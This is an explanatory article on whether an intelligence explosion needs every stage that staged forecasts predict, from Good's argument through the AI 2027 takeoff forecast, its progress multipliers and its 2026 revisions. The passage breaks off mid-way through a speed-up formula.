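# Does an intelligence explosion need every predicted stage?

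## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would it mean for a stage to be required?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems helping to build better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. Academics mostly ignored it for decades, but by 2026 the leading AI companies were talking openly about having AI do more and more of the work of designing its successors.

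Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often describe a series of stages, each of which speeds up progress to the next. AI first automates the writing of software, then the rest of AI research, and then overtakes people at every kind of intellectual work. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, is a well-known example. Whether AI could reach the last stage while skipping some of the earlier ones depends partly on facts about AI research and partly on what "required" means.

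### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, he wrote, provided it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many retellings drop this condition, though Vinge (1993) kept it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

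The philosopher Chalmers (2010) spelled out the steps in *The Singularity*. A machine more intelligent than any human is better than any human at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than the best that humans can design. Humans designed the first machine, so it cannot be more intelligent than the best machine they can design. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. Chalmers added that this holds "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of interest in continuing, or deliberate prevention.

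The chain of reasoning doesn't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. If one generation gains 10 points on some scale, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, every machine is more intelligent than its designer, but none gets more than 20 points above the start. Predicting an explosion therefore requires further assumptions about the size and timing of the gains.

Good's definition also requires superiority at *all* intellectual activities, while his inference uses only one, the design of machines. A machine that designed excellent AI but wrote bad poetry would start the sequence just as well. Good had set a lower bar a few years earlier. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) placed the explosion at the moment when a machine is "good enough" to start designing a better one. Ultraintelligence would therefore be enough to start the explosion, but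 Good gave no reason to think it was necessary.

### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which each generation of AI contributes to making the next, with or without human help. A program rewriting its own code is only one example. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" to mean only that the process feeds back into itself, whichever system does the work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes cases where humans still do almost everything and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole research system, including human researchers, with a delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity.

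Other writers use the phrase for much smaller things. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists models that revise their own answers, models that train on data they generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. These differ a great deal in what they could lead to; a model that revises its own essay, for example, does not make the next model any better.

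On the broad definition, recursive self-improvement has already begun, because AI has helped to find better algorithms for training neural networks and to write the code of new AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three claims: that AI assists AI research, that better AI improves this assistance, and that the process can keep itself going with little human direction. Evidence for the first does not establish the other two. Even a self-reinforcing process may not produce runaway improvement, because scarce computing power, slow experiments or diminishing returns can hold it back.

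Takeoff is the period between AI that can do much of AI research and AI far beyond human ability. Its length is very uncertain. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, wrote that the handover from human-driven to AI-driven progress could take from months to decades, and could make progress twice or a hundred times as fast. They don't say how fast progress must be to count as an "explosion", because they consider any threshold fairly arbitrary.

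### Software and computing power

AI progress has two main inputs, computing power and software. Computing power depends on how many chips developers have and how good the chips are. Davidson and colleagues use "software" broadly to cover everything else: training algorithms, synthetic data, refinements after the main training run, and methods that help a model use computing power better while it works on a problem. With better software, developers can get more ability out of the same chips.

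Each input can feed back on itself. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI, which then searches for even better algorithms. Computing power has two loops. In one, AI designs better chips, and in the other, AI and robots build more chip factories.

The loops run at very different speeds. In March 2025 Davidson and colleagues estimated that training a new leading model takes about three months, and that refining it after training takes much less. Bringing a new chip technology into existing factories and making enough chips to matter takes many months, and building new factories takes years. A three-month software cycle could run twelve times during a three-year factory project.

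AI will probably also automate software before the other two, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can observe their own workflows and generate their own training data. Much of the knowledge in chip design is held by specialists at other companies, who pass it from master to apprentice, and automating chip production would require advanced robots.

The software loop is fast, but if each round of improvement adds too little, progress slows until better or more numerous chips arrive. Davidson and colleagues therefore allow for an explosion that runs on software alone, one that also needs AI-designed chips, and one that needs automated factories as well. Whether automated factories are required depends on how much progress the faster loops can make without them.

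### Three uses of "singularity"

Chalmers and many others use "singularity" as another name for Good's explosion. The word has at least three other uses, which are easy to confuse.

In mathematics, growth has a singularity when it reaches infinity in a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave the standard example in 1985. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, so computing speed passes every finite level before the end of the fourth year. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since the AI researchers might get faster without getting smarter.

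The infinity here comes from the shrinking of the generation time, Forethought's term for the time one round of the loop takes. With a fixed generation time there is no singularity, however large the gains. For example, a quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself once a year goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the quantity is finite on every date. An intelligence explosion can therefore happen without a mathematical singularity. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that such an equation might fit the facts for a while and then break down near some limit.

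Vinge's singularity is a point beyond which prediction fails, where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explained that to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play at Deep Blue's level. This is a claim about the limits of human foresight, and it could be true even if AI improved smoothly. It also fits badly with some other ideas that share the name. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computing speed to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, cannot also hold that nothing after that arrival is predictable.

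People have lately begun using "singularity" loosely to describe the present. In August 2026, Axios reported in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said "We are now, like, in the singularity", that Elon Musk had been making the same argument since January, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had described standing in its "foothills". The article also noted that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. The remarks are decent evidence of how industry leaders feel about the moment, but they don't establish which stages AI has passed.

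### Milestones and inflection points

A milestone is a named level of ability that a forecast expects AI to reach, such as writing software as well as the best engineers. An inflection point is a moment when the pace of progress changes. (In mathematics, the term means only the point where a curve changes the direction in which it bends.) Forecasters often expect the two at the same time, but either can occur without the other.

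Suppose that AI scores 20 on some test of ability today, and that a forecaster has named a score of 50 as the milestone "coding automated". If scores rise by 10 points every year, AI reaches the milestone in three years and then keeps gaining 10 points a year. Progress has not sped up, perhaps because coding was not what limited research. Now suppose that scores rise by 10 points a year for two years, to 40, and by 20 points a year after that, because an AI that is still mediocre at programming has become very good at spotting wasted computation. The pace doubles six months before the milestone, at a score that nobody had named as a milestone.

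Whether a curve has an inflection point can also depend on the scale. Forethought gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, so the same record amounts to exponential growth in a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent. The choice of scale doesn't change the date on which AI reaches a given level, so it is safer to compare how long the same advance takes with and without AI's help than to look for a bend in a chart.

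### Three senses of "required"

A condition is *necessary* for a result if the result cannot occur without it, and *sufficient* if it guarantees the result. Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, illustrates the difference with a trip from Calgary to Vancouver. A scheduled flight is sufficient but not necessary, because a train, a car or a horse would also get you there. Similarly, a staged forecast describes one route to an intelligence explosion, so even a convincing forecast shows at most that its stages are sufficient. Vinge had already listed other routes to superhuman intelligence in 1993, including large computer networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind.

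"Necessary" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* discusses the sentence "If Solange was present, it was a good seminar". Solange's remarks might make seminars good, or she might say little but be good at choosing which seminars to attend, so that her presence is only a sign of a good one. Both readings differ from a plain inference, like that from "it is raining and sunny" to "it is raining". Claims that a stage of AI progress is required fall into much the same categories.

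A stage may be required **by definition**. If a "superhuman AI researcher" means an AI that does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, and the job includes coding, then any such AI can code, so coding ability cannot come later. This tells us little, because coding ability might arrive on the same day as the rest, or might do nothing to bring the rest about. To refute a definitional claim, one has to describe a system that would meet the later definition but not the earlier one. For example, if a forecast's coding milestone requires low cost as well as skill, and its research milestone requires only skill, a highly skilled but very expensive AI could reach the research milestone first.

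A stage may be required **as a cause**, meaning that nobody could build the next stage without it. For instance, someone might argue that automated coding is required because building an AI researcher takes more programming than humans could ever finish. One workable route around the stage would refute this. People might manage to write the code themselves, or a single large training run might produce coding and research abilities together. Even if automated coding came first, that wouldn't show it was required, since it might have contributed little. The answer can also depend on a time limit. It might be possible to build an AI researcher eventually without automated coding, but not within five years.

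Finally, a stage may be required **as evidence**, meaning that forecasters would not be justified in expecting what follows until they had seen that stage. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat milestones roughly this way in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the policy research organisation RAND. They propose that planners revise the assumptions behind slower forecasts if AI completes multiweek software projects on its own, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. Either event could be a useful warning even if it caused nothing. Forecasters don't need a particular sign if another observation, such as a direct measurement of how fast AI research is moving, would justify the same forecast.

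A sign is also of little use if people cannot agree on what counts as seeing it. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, although the two targets sound alike. Some of that gap is real, because businesses would also need time to adopt the machines.

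A single event can make one of the three kinds of claim true and another false. For example, a company using only code written by people might train a model that is, from its first day, both the best programmer and the best AI researcher in the world. The definitional claim about coding would be true because the model can code, but the causal claim would be false because no automated coder helped to build it. Forecasters who had been waiting for automated coding as a warning would have had none.

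## How does a staged forecast get from automated coding to superintelligence?

The most debated staged forecast is *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, published it in April 2025 with the forecaster Eli Lifland. They assumed that AI would take over coding in March 2027 and estimated that superintelligence would follow about a year later. For each gap between milestones, they estimated how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI, and then how much the AI of the time would speed up the work. The human-only estimates add up to 118 years, so the one-year estimate depends on a very large speed-up.

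The forecast covers only software. It holds computing power at its March 2027 level, which is conservative in one respect because companies would keep buying chips.

March 2027 was on the early side of what the forecasters expected. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, although 2027 was still the most likely year. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed.

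### The four milestones

The first milestone is the superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Kokotajlo and Lifland require that the company, using 5% of its computing power, be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. Coding includes setting up experiments, but not thinking of them or deciding which to run first.

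A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same conditions on speed and number. That job includes coding, so the coding stage is required by definition. A brilliant but very expensive AI researcher would meet neither definition, so it would not be an exception.

A superintelligent AI researcher is far better at AI research than any human. The forecasters defined "far better" using the gap in ability between an AI company's median researcher and its best, and placed the superintelligent AI researcher two such gaps above the best. Each gap is a multiple, so if the best researcher's work is worth three times the median researcher's, this AI's work is worth nine times the best researcher's.

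The last milestone, superintelligence, is defined in a similar way but covers every cognitive task. One step is now the gap between the median professional in a whole field and the best one, and the AI must again be two steps above the best.

An AI company could check the first two milestones by comparing the AI's work with that of its own employees. The last two are extrapolations from the human range, because no one has seen research from two steps above the best human.

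### The progress multiplier

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI's help than it would without. With a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI. The forecast assigns a multiplier of 5 to the superhuman coder, 25 to the superhuman AI researcher, 250 to the superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 to superintelligence.

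The multiplier is usually much smaller than the speed-up on any one task. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that superhuman coders would make the coding part of research about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. The forecasters therefore estimated the gain from each way that faster coding would help. A company could give all its chips to its most important project, because they would no longer sit idle while the team wrote code (1.5 to 3 times faster). It could also run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste fewer runs on bugs (1.2 to 2) and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). The forecasters then took off up to 20% because copies of one AI share the same blind spots. The combined estimate was 5.8, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10, but they settled on 5 and described it as "just a guess".

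The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which the forecasters felt was too high, so they turned to surveys. They first assumed that the whole staff worked 30 times as fast on the same chips, which leaves a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the computing power would cut research speed to 60%. The forecasters lowered this to 40% for leading companies, extended it to a thirtieth and got 22%, for a speed-up of about 7. (Their formula actually gives 26%, which would make the speed-up nearly 8.) They multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then roughly halved the result for lack of diversity and got 26.

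A second survey had asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies how much faster progress would be with 30 copies of each colleague working at 30 times the speed. The typical answer was about 5 times. The forecasters doubled it, because the question covered gains from computing power as well as software, and applied the same 2.5 for quality. The result was 24, and they chose 25.

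The closeness of 26 and 24 is weaker support than it looks because both figures include the 2.5, which came from a survey of eight of the forecasters' friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The rejected 417 also casts doubt on the first multiplier, because the same method produced both the 417 and the 5.8. The forecasters acknowledged that this suggests a value below 5.

The forecasters based the last two multipliers on research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue and interpreting the results. The eight friends' median answer was that a company whose researchers all had the best taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose researchers all had median taste. Two such steps give a factor of about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. For superintelligence, the forecasters multiplied by another 8, a rough figure they had lowered to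 allow for diminishing returns.

A common objection to such large multipliers uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If one task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, research can never go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the list of tasks is not fixed. An AI that chose much better experiments would get further with the same amount of slow work. Their logic is sound, but a multiplier of 250 needs research taste far above the best human's. They inferred that such taste is possible because ability doesn't seem to level off near the top of the human range.

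### How long people would take alone

To estimate the gap between superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher, the forecasters considered what the coder might lack. They gave a 15% chance that it lacks nothing, which would make the gap zero. They gave a 25% chance that it lacks skills developers could train with new exercises and similar computing power, which would take people about two years. They gave a 30% chance that the missing skills need much more computing power to train, so people would first have to find more efficient algorithms, and a 30% chance that there is a real scientific obstacle, such as an inability to learn from small amounts of data. Each of these last two cases would take people about five years. Their overall estimate for the non-zero cases was 4 years, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10. They based these figures on a general impression of how quickly the field overcame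 obstacles in the past decade, not on a data set.

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the 19 years for the next gap from inputs that are guesses. They assumed that every doubling of the total research effort so far raises AI's ability by the same factor. They supposed that an AI equal to the company's median researcher takes 10 years of research at the 2025 rate, and that an AI equal to the best takes 5 more. Going from 10 years to 15 is 0.58 of a doubling. The gap from the best researcher to the superintelligent AI researcher is twice as large, so the total has to grow by another 1.17 doublings, from 15 years to about 34, which is 19 more years of research.

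The result is very sensitive to the 5-year estimate. Using 10 years instead gives a gap of 60 years. The forecasters' 80% range for the estimate was 1 to 25 years, and those two ends give gaps of 2.3 and nearly 400 years. Uncertainty in this estimate therefore accounts for almost all of the published range for the gap, 2.3 to 380 years.

The 95-year estimate for the last gap uses the same method and assumes that the jump to superintelligence is about one and a half times as large as the previous jump. The 80% range runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The forecasters thought the upper end was probably too high, but considered it conceivable that software progress would slow dramatically without more chips.

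### The arithmetic

Suppose a gap would take people T years and that the progress multiplier rises from a to b as the work proceeds. Kokotajlo and Lifland made it rise geometrically, so that each equal portion of the work raises it by the same percentage. At a fraction x of the way through, the multiplier is a × (b/a)^x. A small portion of the work, T × dx human-only years, then takes T × dx divided by that multiplier. Adding up all the portions from x = 0 to x = 1 gives

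calendar time = T × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a).

For the first gap, T is 4, a is 5 and b is 25. The bracket is 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16 and the logarithm of 5 is 1.61, so the result is 4 × 0.16 / 1.61 = 0.40 years, or just under five months.

| Gap | Human-only years (80% range) | Multiplier | Years by the formula | Median in the published simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
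| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The formula and the simulation agree closely. The small difference in the first row arises because the simulation includes a 15% chance of a zero gap, which lowers the median from 4 human-only years to about 3.4, and the calendar time to 0.34.

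The three formula results add up to 0.86 years, or about 10 months, but the forecast's median date for superintelligence, April 2028, is 13 months after the superhuman coder. The median total is longer than the sum of the medians because the distributions are lopsided. A gap can be much longer than its median but only a little shorter, and one long gap is enough to delay superintelligence. The 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

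The formula also shows how much the forecast depends on the intermediate stages. If the multiplier stayed at 5 after the superhuman coder, the remaining 118 human-only years would take almost 24 calendar years. If the multiplier rose only when AI reached a milestone, and stayed flat in between, they would take 1.9 years. Automated coding alone therefore falls far short of an explosion in this forecast, which gets its speed from AI that steadily improves at the rest of research.

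The first gap takes up nearly half of the year, although it accounts for only 3% of the human-only years, because the multiplier is lowest there. If the superhuman coder's multiplier were 2 and the others stayed the same, that gap would take about nine months. Halving all four multipliers would double the length of the takeoff. The published ranges don't account for errors in the multipliers, because the simulation varied the human-only times but treated the multipliers as known. The forecasters listed this as a limitation.

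They also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch for estimates. The forecasters' medians were about twice as long for the first gap (0.55 years) and about three times as long for the second (one year), but that would still be very fast.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland, who had by then built a replacement for the forecast, added a disclaimer to the page saying that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

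### The AI Futures Model

The replacement, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), uses one simulation for both the years before automated coding and the takeoff after it. It also lets the supply of chips grow.

The coding milestone is now the Automated Coder, a slightly less demanding standard than the superhuman coder. It is reached when the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI for coding. The superhuman AI researcher remains a milestone, reached when AI makes human researchers obsolete. The later milestones are the superintelligent AI researcher, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) and superintelligence. The model tracks AI research in some detail but translates the result into general ability only very roughly, so its dates for the last two milestones are less certain than the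 others.

The first of the model's three stages ends with the Automated Coder. In the original version, the forecasters estimated when this would arrive using data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The forecasters extended the trend in task length, adjusted it for a likely slowdown in the growth of computing power and for AI's help with research, and guessed what task length would amount to full automation.

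The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the superhuman AI researcher and depends mostly on research taste. The model calculates the company's total research effort by multiplying taste by the rate at which the company can run experiments. AI replaces the researchers it surpasses, so the company's average taste rises slowly while AI overtakes the weakest, and faster as it passes the rest. Each improvement in software takes more effort than the last.

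In the third stage, people no longer contribute. Some simulated runs go from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others progress stalls until more chips arrive. The fastest runs usually include what the forecasters call a taste-only singularity, in which each doubling of ability takes less time than the last only because research taste keeps improving. This happens if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. By then, better coding matters less and less because limited computing power for experiments holds back research.

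The three stages use the same equations. In the 2025 forecast, each milestone had its own separately chosen multiplier. In the new model, the milestones are names for points on a continuous curve, and the equations don't change when AI reaches one. The forecasters divided the story at the Automated Coder and the superhuman AI researcher because they found that new dynamics appear around those points.

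The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. The AI Futures Project attributed the shift mostly to better modelling rather than new evidence. In particular, the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less in the period before full coding automation.

Lifland's version of the model gave a date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved the median to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2085. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. Eight months earlier, the median forecast had been a one-year takeoff. Kokotajlo, who expected the Automated Coder in late 2029, trusted the model less on how fast takeoff would be than on when it would start.

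METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used a much simpler model than the AI Futures Model and reached broadly similar conclusions. It projected that research output would be 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, even without complete automation. The results depended most on how quickly algorithms improve and on how increases in computing power and software quality translate into the share of real tasks that AI can do. METR called its estimates of the rate of algorithmic improvement "still highly uncertain". The agreement between the two models suggests that the AI Futures Model's results don't depend on its complexity, but both models could still be wrong about those two inputs.

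### The 2026 revisions

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, and that Lifland's became earlier by a similar amount.

The August revision changed the model itself. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said that using task length to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what task length corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite length does. They therefore added two other methods and combined all three, with each forecaster choosing the weights.

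Their favourite measure is uplift, which is how much faster a person or team works with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume it doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 for coding in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in the spring of 2028.

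The starting value was very uncertain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound, because a METR study had found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR believed were too low. At the high end, employees at the AI company Anthropic had reported an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey. With a starting value of 1.04 and the same doubling time, the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2030. With a starting value of 4 and the doubling time of about three and a half months that the employee surveys suggest, it arrives in mid-2027.

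*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, considered a fourfold productivity gain very unlikely. Its author defined the gain as equivalent to employees doing everything, including meetings, four times as fast, which is a stricter measure than coding uplift. If the gain were real, the author's median forecast for the Automated Coder would move from about four years away to about 1.3 years.

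The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extended this relationship and guessed what a company's revenue would be when it had just automated coding. They also assumed that revenue growth would soon slow, from about tenfold a year at Anthropic to between fivefold and sevenfold.

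All three methods therefore combine a measured trend with a judgement about the level it has to reach. Benchmark scores, task lengths and revenue are measurements, while surveys of uplift measure what employees believe. The forecasters have to judge what uplift, revenue or task length counts as full automation, and most of their figures for research taste are judgements too. Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence for the date, but one person chose the inputs for all three methods, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

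The August revision also made takeoff somewhat slower. The model had previously applied each software improvement immediately, but a company that finds a better training algorithm has to use it in a training run before it gets a better AI researcher. The new version simulates the leading company's training run, which sets a minimum time between AI generations and makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

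Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, took this as a warning that the model might be missing similar delays, so Halstead made takeoff last at least six months in a quarter of the simulated runs. Halstead also capped many of the slowest runs, because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. Lifland sped up the model's takeoff for a similar reason. The final forecasts therefore account for hardware and wider economic automation through the forecasters' personal adjustments rather than the model's equations.

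Before the August update, some of the forecasters allowed for government intervention in their dates and others did not. Since then, they have all based their dates on the assumption that companies go as fast as is technically feasible.

### How AI 2027 compares with reality

*AI 2027* makes many predictions specific enough to check against events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would start in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. Leaving aside AI's help with research, they expected it to take longer still if growth in computing power and staff slowed.

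By August they had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Part of the change came from new data, but they had also dropped some of the older predictions from the comparison. The averaging method matters about as much. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

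An average can also hide a failure in the part that matters most. A post on the blog Second Thoughts objected that, by the forecasters' own February estimate, uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised the average. One of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is harder to dismiss than a benchmark because customers are paying for the work, but it is only indirect evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, which the staged forecast depends on. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds that uplift looked so far behind partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of the scenario.

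### The November 2026 update

On 10 November 2026 the forecasters shortened their timelines sharply, mainly because of a METR study of Anthropic. The study estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's help alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. They put this speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February they had estimated that uplift, a closely related measure, was far behind the scenario.

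The 1.7 figure includes progress from more computing power, while the progress multiplier covers only software. The 2025 forecast used the rule of thumb that software accounts for about half of progress. By that rule, overall progress that is 1.7 times as fast requires software progress that is about 2.4 times as fast, compared with the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5.

The forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. They used several methods to get the new dates:

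| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in employees' reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software alone can sustain an explosion | during 2027 |
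| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods use METR's estimates or Anthropic's own reports, so they are not independent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence behind METR's estimate, so outsiders could not judge it. METR itself would not have been surprised by any overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3.

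The February 2027 date needs particular caution. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive of the three forecasters', the August model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Discarding every run that doesn't match that speed-up leaves a small and unusual set, and the forecasters know that the model may be wrong in a way that filtering can't fix. When they also required the runs to match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the dates moved later.

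In the December 2025 revision, the forecasters pushed their dates back by years, largely because they expected less help from AI before it fully automated coding. The November evidence suggests that the older forecast may have been more accurate on this point.

Some observers thought the update went too far. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with its direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In the same month the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that the real tasks AI could complete there were much shorter than those in *AI 2027* or in forecasts that extend METR's trend. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time also grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied.

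Naam's figures are strong evidence against using task length to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive. They are less of a problem for the November forecast, which relies mainly on a direct estimate of how fast Anthropic's AI is improving. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company had not published any that was comparably detailed. AI could also speed up research a good deal while completing only short tasks, if there were enough of them and people combined the results.

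The simple extrapolations in the November update go directly from the current pace of research to the superhuman AI researcher, with no separate date for the Automated Coder. In April 2025, the forecasters had started their timeline at automated coding.

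## Can a stage be skipped, merged with another or reached out of order?

A stage can be skipped only if there is a workable way around it. A forecaster can leave automated coding out of a calculation, but AI will still have to learn to code. One system might pass two milestones at once, or research might speed up greatly while people still do part of the work. Abilities might also arrive in an order that no forecaster listed, and a new learning method might skip several stages.

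### One system that passes two milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher. One of their reasons was Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. This makes it hard to guess which skill AI will master last. If it is coding, the first AI to master it will already have the other research skills. Skill at coding might also carry over to the rest of research without much extra training. Or great engineers and great scientists might share habits of planning and noticing when they are stuck, and differ only in what they know.

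In most of the other cases, the coder would lack only practice at the right tasks. Developers would then build new exercises in which the AI manages a team of superhuman coders to do things like replicate a paper or predict the result of an experiment before it runs. Many such exercises are hard to mark, because good research has no answer key. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that judging how faithfully a program reflects what a scientist wanted is also hard, so whatever solved that problem might work again. They also thought that most real scientific obstacles big enough to rule out an AI researcher in 2027 would rule out the superhuman coder too.

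The 15% is the chance of no gap, but a very short gap would look much the same from outside. In the mildest non-zero case, people working alone would need about two years to close the gap. With a progress multiplier that rises from 5 to 25, the same work takes about ten weeks, less than the roughly three months needed to train a leading model. The forecasters' full range for the gap implies a nearly 40% chance that the two milestones come within three months of each other.

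Merging the milestones removes the period in which people direct superhuman coders, along with any warning it would have given. It would also shorten the takeoff, because that first period takes up about four of the 13 months between the median dates in the 2025 forecast.

METR's simpler forecasting model merges the two milestones by treating research taste and software engineering as one skill, so its dates could apply to either. The model cannot forecast how fast AI would advance after that, because superhuman research taste might make AI development many times more efficient and the model has no separate variable for research taste.

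### Faster research with people still involved

Research can speed up long before AI can do all of it. Suppose that AI does a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The time for a project falls from 1 to (1 − f) + f/s, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

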